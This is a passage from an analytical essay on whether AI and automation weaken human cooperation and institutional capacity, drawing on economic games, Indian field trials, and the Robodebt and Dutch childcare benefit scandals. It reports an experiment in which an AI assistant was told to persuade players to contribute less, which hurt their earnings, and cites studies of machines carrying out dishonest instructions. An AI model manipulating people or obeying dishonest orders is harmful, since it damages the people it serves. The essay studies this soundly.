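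The question also covered only stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, not carbon taxes, AI safety rules or people's own efforts to save energy. Somebody who learns that AI saves energy can reasonably think that AI companies need less environmental regulation. That person has changed their mind about the size of a problem, whereas moral hazard would mean neglecting a problem because they expected AI to solve it. The same readers became much more supportive of government subsidies, so good news about AI didn't make them want the government to do less in general.

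Good news about AI in buildings also made people about 8 points more likely to say they would buy a chatbot subscription, although chatbots don't make heating more efficient. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people see different kinds of AI as a single category. This result may matter more for institutions than the previous one, because if officials think the same way, success with a simple heating control system could make them too trusting of a system that decides who receives a benefit.

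### From opinions and games to institutions

An institution can lose capacity without any change in public opinion. Farmers in Tamil Nadu bought pumps and stopped clearing channels, and donors left Thailand's malaria programme once cases were rare. Neither decision required voters to stop caring about water or malaria. Conversely, a fall of a few points in support for regulation weakens a regulator only if politicians notice it, cut the budget and keep it low long enough for experienced staff to leave. Opinion experiments can measure the fall in support but can't show how often the later steps follow.

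The geoengineering games come closer to real collective action because players' choices affect one another. But the researchers reshuffled the groups after every round and didn't let players talk, to keep the rounds independent. This removed most of what makes up an institution, such as agreed rules, reputations and people with particular jobs. The Colombian villagers mostly knew one another, and nine of their groups could make agreements, so their game is the best evidence here about institutions, though it didn't involve a technology.

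None of these experiments removed the outside solution afterwards, but the firewood game could easily be extended to do so. Groups could first talk and settle on their own arrangement, then play several rounds with a rule or a machine, and finally play without it. If they collected more firewood in the last stage than groups that never had outside help, the help would have damaged their ability to cooperate. If they returned to their old arrangement within a round or two, the damage would hardly matter. The same design would work with an AI system that makes some of the group's choices.

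The games also don't test the effect of a long run of success. In the 2023 experiment by Cherry and colleagues, players didn't learn whether the technology had worked until the session was over, and they began every round with a full set of tokens. They had no chance to become complacent or to forget how to manage without the technology. Both may happen to staff in a public office that has used a reliable AI system for ten years.

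## Experiments in which AI takes part in cooperation

In the geoengineering games, players could fall back on the technology. Other researchers have given a machine a part in the game. It may play for people, play beside them, try to persuade them, draft their agreements or divide up what they share. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) review this work in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* and conclude that AI neither consistently erodes nor consistently strengthens cooperation. Nearly all the experiments measure what people do while the machine is present. Only one of those below also measures how people cooperate after it has gone, and it did so with just 15 pairs.

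### A game with a target

Several of the experiments use the collective-risk dilemma, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 as a model of climate policy. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 units, players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that they all lose everything.

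Paying 2 units every round is a fair share, and if everyone does so, each player finishes with 20. If nobody pays, each has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average, so the group is much better off reaching the target. But a player who pays nothing while the other five pay 24 each keeps all 40. A player who pays a fair share in a group that ends two units short has only a one-in-ten chance of keeping the remaining 20, so distrust can make a group fail as easily as greed can. Half of the groups in the original experiment reached the target. When the chance of loss was only 10%, none did, which was sensible because paying nothing was then worth 36 on average.

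### Sending a delegate

In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues had people hand the whole game to a simple computer program, or agent. Ninety people picked an agent from a list of five. Three always paid 0, 2 and 4 units respectively, one paid only if the other players had paid little in the round before, and one paid only if they had paid enough. Another 48 people programmed their own agent by setting its first payment and its response to the other players. A further 48 played in mixed groups, alongside agents taken from groups that had succeeded. A comparison group of 72 people played for themselves.

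| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Six agents chosen from the list | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Six agents that people had programmed | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 (69%) |

Groups that delegated did better, but there were few of them. If delegation made no difference, chance alone would put them this far ahead about one time in six. The researchers also hadn't assigned people at random to delegate or not, because those who played for themselves came from an earlier experiment. The pandemic prevented further sessions, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021).

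Fernández Domingos and colleagues think agents help by committing people in advance. Someone who sees another player pay nothing in round four may get angry and stop paying, but an agent keeps paying as programmed. But players' gains also became more unequal. Suppose one person picks the agent that never pays and the other five pick the one that always pays 4 units each round. The fund reaches 120 units after six rounds, and the five finish with 16 units each, while the person whose agent paid nothing keeps 40.

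Most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time, although those who had programmed their agent were more willing to delegate again. In the mixed groups, 12 of the 15 people whose groups failed thought the humans had paid more, but the agents had paid slightly more.

A larger follow-up didn't confirm that delegation helps. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), 460 people played in groups of four, with a target of 80 units and a 50% chance of losing everything if they missed it. In the first game, 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with 42 of the 71 that programmed agents. The gap came mainly from groups whose players could contribute any whole number of units from 0 to 4, where 91% of the groups playing for themselves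 succeeded but only about half of those with agents did. When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4, success rates didn't differ significantly.

On average, the groups that delegated paid in at least as much as those that didn't, but some overshot the target and others fell short, because nobody could adjust an agent once the game had begun. People playing for themselves could watch the fund and top it up. Delegation seems to have made it easier to carry out a decision but harder to correct a mistake, and an institution needs to do both.

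Everyone then played a second game that they hadn't expected. People whose agents had failed reprogrammed them to pay more, whereas groups that had failed on their own tended to pay even less. Only seven groups had failed on their own, so this is weak evidence that delegation keeps cooperation going for longer. (At a 50% risk, giving up isn't clearly a mistake either, since paying a fair share and paying nothing are both worth 20 on average.)

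Delegation may also make dishonesty easier. Yasseri and colleagues cite experiments in which machines carried out dishonest instructions that a human go-between might have refused. An office that replaces its clerks with software that carries out any instruction would lose the safeguard of a possible refusal.

### A machine among the players

In two-player games, people often cooperate less with a partner if they believe it is a machine. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which bots were better than humans at getting a partner to cooperate, but lost this advantage when their partners learned they were bots.

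Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested whether the same thing happens in groups. The 236 participants played ten rounds in groups of three people and one bot. Each round, every player had 100 tokens to keep or contribute to a common fund, which grew by half and was then shared equally. Some groups were told that the bot was an AI, and others that it was a human. The bot contributed everything, nothing, or the group's average contribution from the previous round.

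The label made little difference to how much people contributed. In both sets of groups, people paid in about 40 to 50 tokens at first and 30 to 40 by the end, and Mutzner and colleagues could rule out an average difference of more than 5 tokens. More surprisingly, the bot's behaviour also made little difference, even when it paid in nothing. Players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who was holding back. People who can see who contributes, such as farmers who know which household skipped the canal cleaning, might react quite differently.

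Afterwards, each player chose once whether to cooperate with one member of the group. The label again made no difference. This comes close to measuring how playing with AI affects people's later cooperation, but every group had contained a bot, so no comparison group had played only with humans.

In theory, a machine's behaviour could greatly affect whether people cooperate. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated players whose strategies evolved over thousands of generations. Suppose five players can pay tokens into a fund that multiplies contributions by r and shares the total equally. Each token returns r/5 to the player who paid it, so a selfish player pays only if r is at least 5. Machines that always pay don't change this threshold, because the player benefits from their tokens either way. But if two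 of the other four players are machines that copy the player, a decision to pay brings in three tokens instead of one, and paying is worthwhile once r reaches about 1.67.

Without the machines, cooperation would again require an r of 5, and a player who had been cooperating only for the payoff would stop. Real people might have developed a habit or a sense of duty by then, but the simulation doesn't include that.

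### Persuasion in both directions

Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, gave players an AI assistant that argued with them. The 1,283 participants played 307 games of five rounds, usually in groups of five. Each player had 10 tokens a round, and a group had to contribute an average of at least 6 per player to prevent a flood. If it contributed less, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost the tokens they had kept that round.

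After making a first choice, some players chatted with the assistant for at least 30 seconds and could then change it. The assistant was instructed to persuade them to pay either more or less. In some games it also adapted its arguments to whether a player cared more about the group or about their own gains. Other players read a fixed message urging cooperation, and the comparison group received neither.

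| What players received | Average payment, out of 10 | Rounds in which the group reached the target, out of 5 | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| AI urging cooperation | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| AI urging cooperation, personalised | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| AI urging selfishness | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| AI urging selfishness, personalised | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

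Small changes in contributions greatly affected how often groups succeeded, because most groups were just above the 6 tokens they needed. The cooperative assistant's effect largely faded after the first round, while the selfish assistant's effect lasted through all five. Møller and colleagues worry that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation.

They may be right, but the selfish assistant typically suggested paying 2 or 3 tokens less, while the cooperative one suggested paying only 1 more. Groups without any help already succeeded in three-quarters of rounds, which left more room for harm than for improvement. The selfish advice was also bad, since the people who received it earned less. The cooperative effect faded while the assistant was still advising players, so the fading isn't evidence about what happens when an assistant is removed.

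### Groups with no people in them

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) replaced all the human players in Milinski's game with language models. They ran 3,950 games with five models, varied the chance of loss from zero to 100%, and compared the results with those of Milinski's human groups.

The human groups had responded to the risk, but most of the models didn't. Four of the five paid roughly a fair share at every level of risk above zero, and four paid even when there was no risk and every payment was wasted. When the researchers asked separately which choice would earn more, several models mostly answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk, but they still paid the same amount.

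Success rates can hide this kind of failure. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players and groups of Grok 4.20 players both reached the target every time. But the Gemini players kept an average of 20 units each and the Grok players only 5, because the Grok players continued to pay into a fund that was already full. Qwen3-235B players paid a fair share for nine rounds, then nearly all paid nothing in the last, so their groups reached the target in only 2% of games. Groups with one Qwen player and five Gemini players failed in 19 of 30 games.

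Huynh and colleagues chose the kind of models that companies might plausibly run in large numbers, not the strongest models of 2026. Stronger models may adapt better, although the paper cites evidence that models built to reason at length can free-ride more. However, an overseer who saw nine rounds of reliable payments would have had no warning of the tenth, and only someone who understood the game would have seen that a group reaching its target every time was wasting most of its money.

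Organisations that keep whichever agents earn the most could make groups less likely to reach a shared target, because the agent that pays least in any group finishes with the most. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents that copied high earners, the population came to favour Qwen. At a 90% risk, its groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the model was picked at random. In a population of 30, however, copying favoured the fair-sharing Gemini model at moderate and high risk. Rules also matter for other tasks. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) found that small models with good rules for pooling evidence could outperform a larger model without them.

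### Mediators and allocators

In October 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The paper describes the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement by giving one another reasons under fair conditions. Each member of a small group wrote their view on a political question. One language model drafted several joint statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system picked the draft with the broadest predicted support. The members then criticised this draft and the AI revised it.

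In total, 5,734 people in Britain took part. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together. An online citizens' assembly representative of the British population produced similar results.

A 56% share is a narrow lead, since 50% would mean no preference, and the human mediators in the main comparison were members of the public, not professionals. The participants never spoke to one another directly, and they gave up nothing by agreeing to a statement. AI has had less success in games where players have to pay for the common good. Møller and colleagues cite five studies from 2025 and 2026 to support the view that it does little or nothing for cooperation in those games.

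Raphael Koster and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, gave an AI more power in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025). In each round, the AI divided a common pool among four players. Each player decided how much of their share to return, and the returned amount grew before going back into the pool. If the players kept too much, the pool ran out. The researchers first trained software to imitate human players, let the AI practise on it, and then tested the AI with real people.

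Groups in which the AI set the shares gained more overall than groups under simpler rules. Equal shares give players little reason to return anything, and shares that depend strictly on what each player returned leave anyone who falls behind with too little to recover. The AI gave generously when the pool was full. When players held back, it cut their shares for a while and later included them again.

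Koster and colleagues then studied what the AI was doing and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. The rule worked about as well, and players liked it better. A group could in principle keep using such a rule without the AI, so an AI that helps design rules may leave a group better able to manage on its own than one that has to apply them. But the players didn't design this rule, and they had no practice in recognising when it needed to change.

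### After the machine is gone

The table lists each experiment and whether its participants later had to manage without the machine.

| Role of the machine | Comparison group | Did people later manage without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate, 2022 | People playing for themselves | No |
| Delegate, 2025 | People playing for themselves | No, the second game kept the agents |
| Fellow player | Groups told that the bot was human | For one choice, but every group had had a bot |
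| Persuader | No message, or a fixed one | No |
| Whole group | Earlier human groups | No people took part |
| Mediator | Human mediators | No |
| Allocator | Simpler sharing rules | No |
| Driving aid, 2023 | Unaided drivers | Yes, for five rounds |

*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) describes the driving experiment. The two people in each of 150 pairs drove small robot cars over the internet, heading towards each other on a single-track road. The faster they reached the far end, the more they earned. To avoid a crash, at least one driver had to pull off the road, which cut that car's speed by 75%. Over ten rounds, a pair could share the delay fairly by taking turns to pull off.

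Some cars had automatic braking, which stopped the car once before a collision and left the driver to decide what to do. Others had automatic steering, which made both cars swerve at the last moment. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send each other the messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you".

| Equipment | Rounds with turn-taking, no messages | Rounds with turn-taking, messages allowed |
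|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic steering made crashes less common but took away drivers' reason to take turns. Suppose a clear run earns 10, pulling off the road earns 6, and an automatic swerve, which happens when neither driver gives way, earns each of them 7. Keeping going always earns more than giving way, so both drivers keep going and get 7 each. If they took turns, they would average 8. Concrete headworks in Nepal could similarly remove upstream farmers' reason to share their water.

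Automatic braking didn't have this effect. It left the decision to the drivers, and among pairs without messages it raised the share of rounds in which one driver gave way from about 35% to 49%. This fits the idea that a machine is less likely to erode cooperation if people still have to make the important choice.

Shirado and colleagues tested the effect of withdrawing automatic steering in a smaller experiment with messages. Fifteen pairs drove five rounds with the steering and then five without, and the researchers told both drivers about the change. They report that the harm to turn-taking persisted without the steering, and suggest that people need time to rebuild an unspoken agreement.

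This is what one would expect if relying on a machine causes atrophy, but the evidence is thin. It comes from 15 pairs of strangers who drove toy cars for a few more rounds. These pairs had never learned to take turns before they got the steering, so it may have kept a habit from forming rather than destroyed one. Another 15 pairs drove by hand first and then with the steering, but they never went back to driving by hand. Neither group therefore went through all three stages, as an institution that adopts AI and later loses it would.

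In a later study, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), the same laboratory again found that automatic steering makes drivers more self-interested. A more realistic setting encouraged drivers to communicate and give way to each other, but the steering had a stronger effect.

### A larger withdrawal experiment

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists two relevant open questions: whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative, and how short experiments relate to long-term change. A larger withdrawal experiment, with the same three stages as the one suggested for the firewood game, could answer much of the first question and begin to answer the second.

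Groups of five would manage a shared resource, such as a simulated reservoir, and could talk by text message. Every group would first manage alone for ten rounds, to give it time to develop some rules and to provide the researchers with a baseline. The researchers would then randomly assign each group to one of four conditions for the next 20 rounds.

| Condition | What happens in the second stage | What it is for |
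|---|---|---|
| Alone | Members go on managing without help | The main comparison |
| AI decides | An AI sets each member's share of the water | Tests the effect of delegation |
| AI assists | An AI keeps records and drafts rules, and members decide | Tests for complementarity |
| Pause | Members do an unrelated task | Shows the effect of missing practice |

In the third stage, no group would have AI, and all would have to write and enforce their own rules. Researchers would also make the reservoir refill more slowly, without telling the groups. They could then measure each part of institutional capacity separately: how soon somebody notices the change, how long the group takes to agree on a new rule, how often members keep to it, and whether they revise it if it fails.

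The pause condition matters because groups that manage alone get 20 more rounds of practice than groups whose AI decides for them. If the AI-decides groups later did worse than the groups that managed alone but no worse than the paused groups, lack of practice would be the likely cause, and regular drills might prevent the loss. If they also did worse than the paused groups, relying on the AI would itself have done harm, perhaps by teaching people to wait for instructions.

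The experiment would need to be much larger than the one with the cars. Suppose 70% of the groups that had managed alone kept the reservoir from running dry. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% in another condition, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 90 groups in each condition. With four conditions and five people per group, they would need about 1,800 people, which is more than Møller and colleagues recruited but still feasible.

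Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them manually. It would be useful to test for a similar effect by replacing two members of some groups during the second stage with newcomers who had never managed the reservoir by hand. If only these groups struggled later, the AI would have caused the damage by interrupting the passing of skills to new members. Researchers would have to plan for this variation from the start because it would require more groups.

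Habits have little time to fade in an afternoon, so the second stage should ideally run for weeks, with a short session every few days. Even then, the groups would have no staff to dismiss and no finance ministry that might stop paying for a human backup.

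## Field trials and official inquiries into automated government

An afternoon experiment with a simulated reservoir can't show what happens to a public office that relies on a technology for years. Field trials and official inquiries come closer. In India, economists persuaded officials to introduce new technology in randomly chosen places first, so that the places still waiting could serve as a comparison. In Australia and the Netherlands, benefit checks did so much harm that official inquiries later used internal records to work out what had gone wrong. The trials measure average effects over a year or two. Inquiries are much more detailed, but governments rarely hold one into a system that works.

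### Fingerprint cards in Andhra Pradesh

India guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid work a year, mostly on small irrigation and land projects. Officials have stolen much of the money. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) gives an example in which a worker earns 100 rupees, but the village official who keeps the records reports 150 and pays out 90. The official keeps 60 rupees, and the worker may notice only the 10 missing from the wage. Some officials also claim wages for people who never worked or don't exist.

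In 2006 the state of Andhra Pradesh began a project to pay these wages, and pensions for people who can't work, using cards that store the owner's fingerprints. A portable reader checks one of the owner's ten fingers, chosen at random, against the card. The state also changed who handed over the cash. Workers used to travel to a post office, but under the new system banks and their contractors hired local women to pay people in their own village.

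Muralidharan and colleagues randomized the order in which parts of eight districts, with about 19 million rural people, got the cards. They compared 112 subdistricts that got the cards early with 45 that got them at least two years later, and surveyed about 8,000 households in 2012.

| | Without the cards | Effect of introducing them |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent collecting a wage payment | 112 minutes | 22 minutes less |
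| Wait between work and payment | 34 days | 6 to 10 days less |
| A household's weekly earnings from the scheme | 146 rupees | 35 rupees more |
| Share of wage money that never reached workers | 31% | 13 points less |
| Households that got work from the scheme | 42% | 7 points more |

The fall in missing money is the least certain of these results. If the cards had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 11% of the time. The rise in earnings is more certain, and because the state was spending about the same as before, less money was probably going missing. The workers' saved time alone was worth about $4.5 million a year, slightly more than the $4 million it cost to run the new system for wage payments.

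The technology and the reorganisation seem to have done different jobs. In villages that had switched to the new system, people without cards got their wages just as quickly as people with them, so the speed probably came from the new paymasters. Missing money fell only among cardholders, which suggests that theft fell because of the fingerprint check. (Nobody assigned cards at random within a village, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison.)

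These gains took years of official effort. By late 2009 the banks responsible for the eight districts had made very little progress, and in early 2010 the state gave their contracts to banks that had already made the system work elsewhere. Two years later, only about half of payments went to people with cards. In 2013 the state nearly scrapped the project, because local officials who were losing income passed complaints up to politicians and rarely passed on praise. The trial helped save it, partly by showing that 90% of the workers who had used or enrolled for the cards preferred them. Andhra Pradesh was also already better run than many other Indian states, as VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* points out.

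The state never made fingerprints compulsory, so people without a card could still collect their money against a paper list. Muralidharan and colleagues first saw this as a loophole, since it let some fictitious workers stay on the books, but they came to think it had protected real workers from losing their pay. Because of the list, staff also still made payments by hand every week. Most workers worried that the fingerprint reader might fail. If the state had abolished the paper list, it could have done little for them when that happened.

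### Time clocks in Rajasthan

In Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan, a 2003 survey found village health centres closed 56% of the time, usually because the nurse hadn't come to work. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) tested a remedy that the district government introduced with Seva Mandir, a local charity. Nurses had to stamp a register three times a day with a tamper-proof machine that printed the date and time. Seva Mandir collected the registers and sent the results to the health administration. Nurses who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month were supposed to lose pay, and to be suspended if they did so again.

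In the main experiment, Seva Mandir monitored nurses on Mondays at 33 randomly chosen centres and did not monitor those at 39 others. Researchers then made unannounced visits to see who was there.

| Nurse present on a Monday | Monitored centres | Other centres |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |

These figures come from only 265 visits, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the official records show how the effect disappeared. As nurses stopped coming, the registers recorded more "machine problems" and more "exempt days", on which a nurse was supposedly working elsewhere, but no more absences. Some of the machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall. Nurses also reported more surveys and vaccination work in the field, which nobody could check, though the number of official meetings did not increase. Their supervisors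 granted these excuses or let them pass, and refused to show the researchers their own lists.

Banerjee and colleagues think that the health officials wanted to avoid a fight. The officials couldn't easily refuse the scheme because the head of the district had proposed it, but they also had to face angry nurses. Excusing absences kept both sides quiet. Patients put little pressure on the officials because most had already given up on the public centres. Even in the months when more nurses came to work, they treated no more people.

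The time clocks made it easier for the administration to notice absence, but officials didn't act on the information. Seva Mandir had earlier halved teacher absence in its own schools with a similar combination of monitoring and pay, but in that case the organisation that recorded absences also wanted to reduce them.

### Does technology amplify the capacity already there?

The two trials fit a well-known claim about technology in poor countries. In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, Toyama (2011) argued that technology multiplies what people and institutions already want and are able to do, but can't make up for what they lack. He drew on work by Philip Agre on politics and by Mark Warschauer on schools. Warschauer found that computers helped well-run schools and did little or nothing for struggling ones. Toyama asked readers to imagine a university researcher and a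 poor farmer who each get a computer and a day to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more because of better education, contacts and confidence.

If he is right, technology widens the gap between strong and weak institutions. Suppose one office handles 80 cases a week correctly and another handles 10. A tool that doubles their output raises it to 160 and 20, so the gap grows from 70 cases to 140. If the tool instead added 40 cases to each, the gap would stay at 70.

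Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, applies the claim to AI, arguing that institutions that can't define a problem or coordinate a response "will simply automate their dysfunction more quickly". Her example is the American government's personnel office, which keeps paper retirement files underground in Pennsylvania. AI could extract the data from scanned files in moments, but however capable it was, an application would barely move faster while somebody still had to fetch the paper.

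In Communications of the ACM, Toyama went further and called technology an amplifier "and only an amplifier". The Andhra Pradesh trial is hard to reconcile with that claim, because the fingerprint check made stealing harder for local officials who wanted to steal. Toyama could reply that it amplified the intentions of senior officials, who wanted the theft to stop. But among enough officials, there will always be someone whose intentions match the result. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure capacity and motivation before the technology arrives and then predict where it will work. In Andhra Pradesh, the benefits didn't differ significantly between villages with different starting conditions, which is some evidence that technology doesn't simply multiply what is already there, at least within one state.

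The comparison with Rajasthan is also limited because paying wages is a different task from getting nurses to work, and the smartcard project had far more money and attention from senior officials. The trials make it plausible that a technology needs an institution willing to use it, but they differ in too many ways to show how much that willingness matters.

The amplification claim also treats an institution's capacity as fixed before the technology arrives. But a strong institution might gain most from a tool at first and then dismiss the people who made it strong. Neither Indian trial could detect this loss of capacity, because neither tested how the institution performed after the tool was withdrawn.

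### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, pays benefits every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what a person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records usually show only what an employer paid over a longer period, often a whole year. From 2015, the government used these records to claim back supposed overpayments in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints part of the report of the official inquiry, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland.

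If a person didn't explain a difference between the two sets of figures, the system spread the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period. Suppose, with simplified rules, that a benefit is worth $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar a person earns above $200. A student works full-time for half the year, earning $1,600 a fortnight, then studies for the other half, earning nothing and claiming the benefit.

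| Each fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights of study |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,600 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit paid | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due by law | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due after averaging | not claimed | $200 |

The student has received the right amount, but averaging makes each of the 13 benefit payments look $300 too high, which produces a debt of $3,900. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to $4,290. The calculation would have been correct for somebody who earned $800 every fortnight, but many people claim benefits because their income isn't steady. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially likely to get a false result because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

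### The checks it removed and the warnings it survived

Centrelink had compared its figures with tax records for years, but had treated a difference only as a reason to look further. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the difference remained, asked the employer for more detailed pay records. Officers used averages too, but in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement.

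Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years with as little staff time as possible. People now had to disprove their debts, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected the averaging rule to decide a large number of cases.

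People inside and outside the government recognised the problem early. In late 2014, lawyers at the department responsible for welfare policy advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and a policy adviser warned that it could produce wrong debts. In February 2015, ministers were briefed that the law would have to change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary. Whiteford warned publicly about the problem in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Tribunals repeatedly ruled against averaging, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts, but the government kept using it.

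The Robodebt scheme had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people by the time it stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023) reports that the government had wrongly collected more than $750 million from 381,000 of them. Mothers told the inquiry about children who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

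In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled the debts based on averaging. It repaid what it had collected and agreed to add $112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million, after lawyers reopened the case using evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered. Holmes found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and that officials had hidden its lack of a legal basis. She also referred some people for possible civil or criminal proceedings, in a chapter the government kept sealed.

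### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefits in advance, based on their expected income and hours of care, and settle any difference with the tax authority afterwards. They must also pay part of the cost themselves. For years, the authority reclaimed the whole benefit if parents couldn't prove they had paid their full share.

Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, of which the state pays €8,000. The parents should pay €2,000 but can prove they paid only €1,500. They can account for 95% of the bill, so a proportionate rule would let them keep 95% of the benefit and repay €400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would have to repay the full €8,000. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros because the authority reclaimed several years of benefits at once.

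The authority also used a statistical model, trained on earlier cases, to pick out applications likely to contain errors. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications without knowing why the model had selected them. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was discriminatory.

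Once the authority had recorded a debt, the collection system could withhold the family's rent and healthcare benefits to recover the money. Parents whom officials had marked as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence couldn't get an affordable payment plan, and often couldn't get help from the municipality's debt service either. In some years officials applied this label mainly because the debt was large.

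In *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy*, Rik Peeters and Arjan Widlak (2023) trace much of the harm to these connections. They argue that when agencies act on one another's data, no single official remains responsible for a citizen's problem. The person on the telephone couldn't reopen the assessment. The collector could see a debt but had no authority to question it, and the municipal debt adviser couldn't remove a label the tax authority had applied. Each of them might have followed the rules while the family lost its home.

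*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and judges as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. *Blind to People and the Law*, the report of a fuller parliamentary inquiry in 2024, examined fraud policy across several benefits and warned that something similar could happen again. The state has offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000.

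### Which harm came from the machines?

Much of this harm came from political choices that officials could have carried out without automation. Centrelink staff ran a manual version of Robodebt in 2015 and also relied on the tax office's figures to raise debts when people didn't respond. In the Netherlands, a team of officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families in 2014, having chosen them without a model because they suspected the childminding agency the families used. The all-or-nothing rule also came from law and policy, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it for years.

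Automation made the harm much larger. At 20,000 reviews a year, Centrelink would have needed 43 years to work through the 866,857 differences in the original plan. The government could have hired more staff, but their wages would have used up much of the expected saving. The limited number of staff had unintentionally protected people from a bad rule. Automation also introduced new errors. According to the Royal Commission, the online system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name appeared in two forms.

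The loss of institutional capacity is harder to measure. Robodebt's savings depended on removing the step in which a compliance officer read a file and contacted the person, which was also the work that maintained the skill. This resembles atrophy, but people in the institution could still recognise a wrong debt, and its lawyers saw the problem before the scheme began. No one there had both the power and the will to stop it, and disuse doesn't explain that. Holmes put more weight on pressure for savings and on public servants who were too eager to please ministers.

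The Dutch government lost the ability to correct a mistake across several agencies, though some of that ability may never have existed. Officials designed the benefit system in the 2000s to run on automatic payments and shared data, so there was no earlier period when a caseworker handled a family's whole situation. It is fairer to say that automation let the government create a large benefit without building a way to hear objections and correct mistakes than to say that an existing one atrophied.

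| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Would have done harm by hand | Treating an average as proof of a debt | Reclaiming the whole benefit over a small shortfall |
| Harm that automation added | Hundreds of thousands of debts with little human review | Selection by a biased model, and debts that spread between agencies |
| Capacity missing or lost | Officers who checked each case before raising a debt | An official able to correct a case from start to finish |

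Australia has since tried to rebuild with thousands of new permanent posts, which the responsible minister, Bill Shorten, described as "putting the 'human' back into human services", according to InDaily Queensland. This suggests that a government can recover at least some of the capacity by paying for it. But the number of posts doesn't show how many of the new staff can recognise a wrong decision, and training people to do so takes time.

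### What the correction depended on

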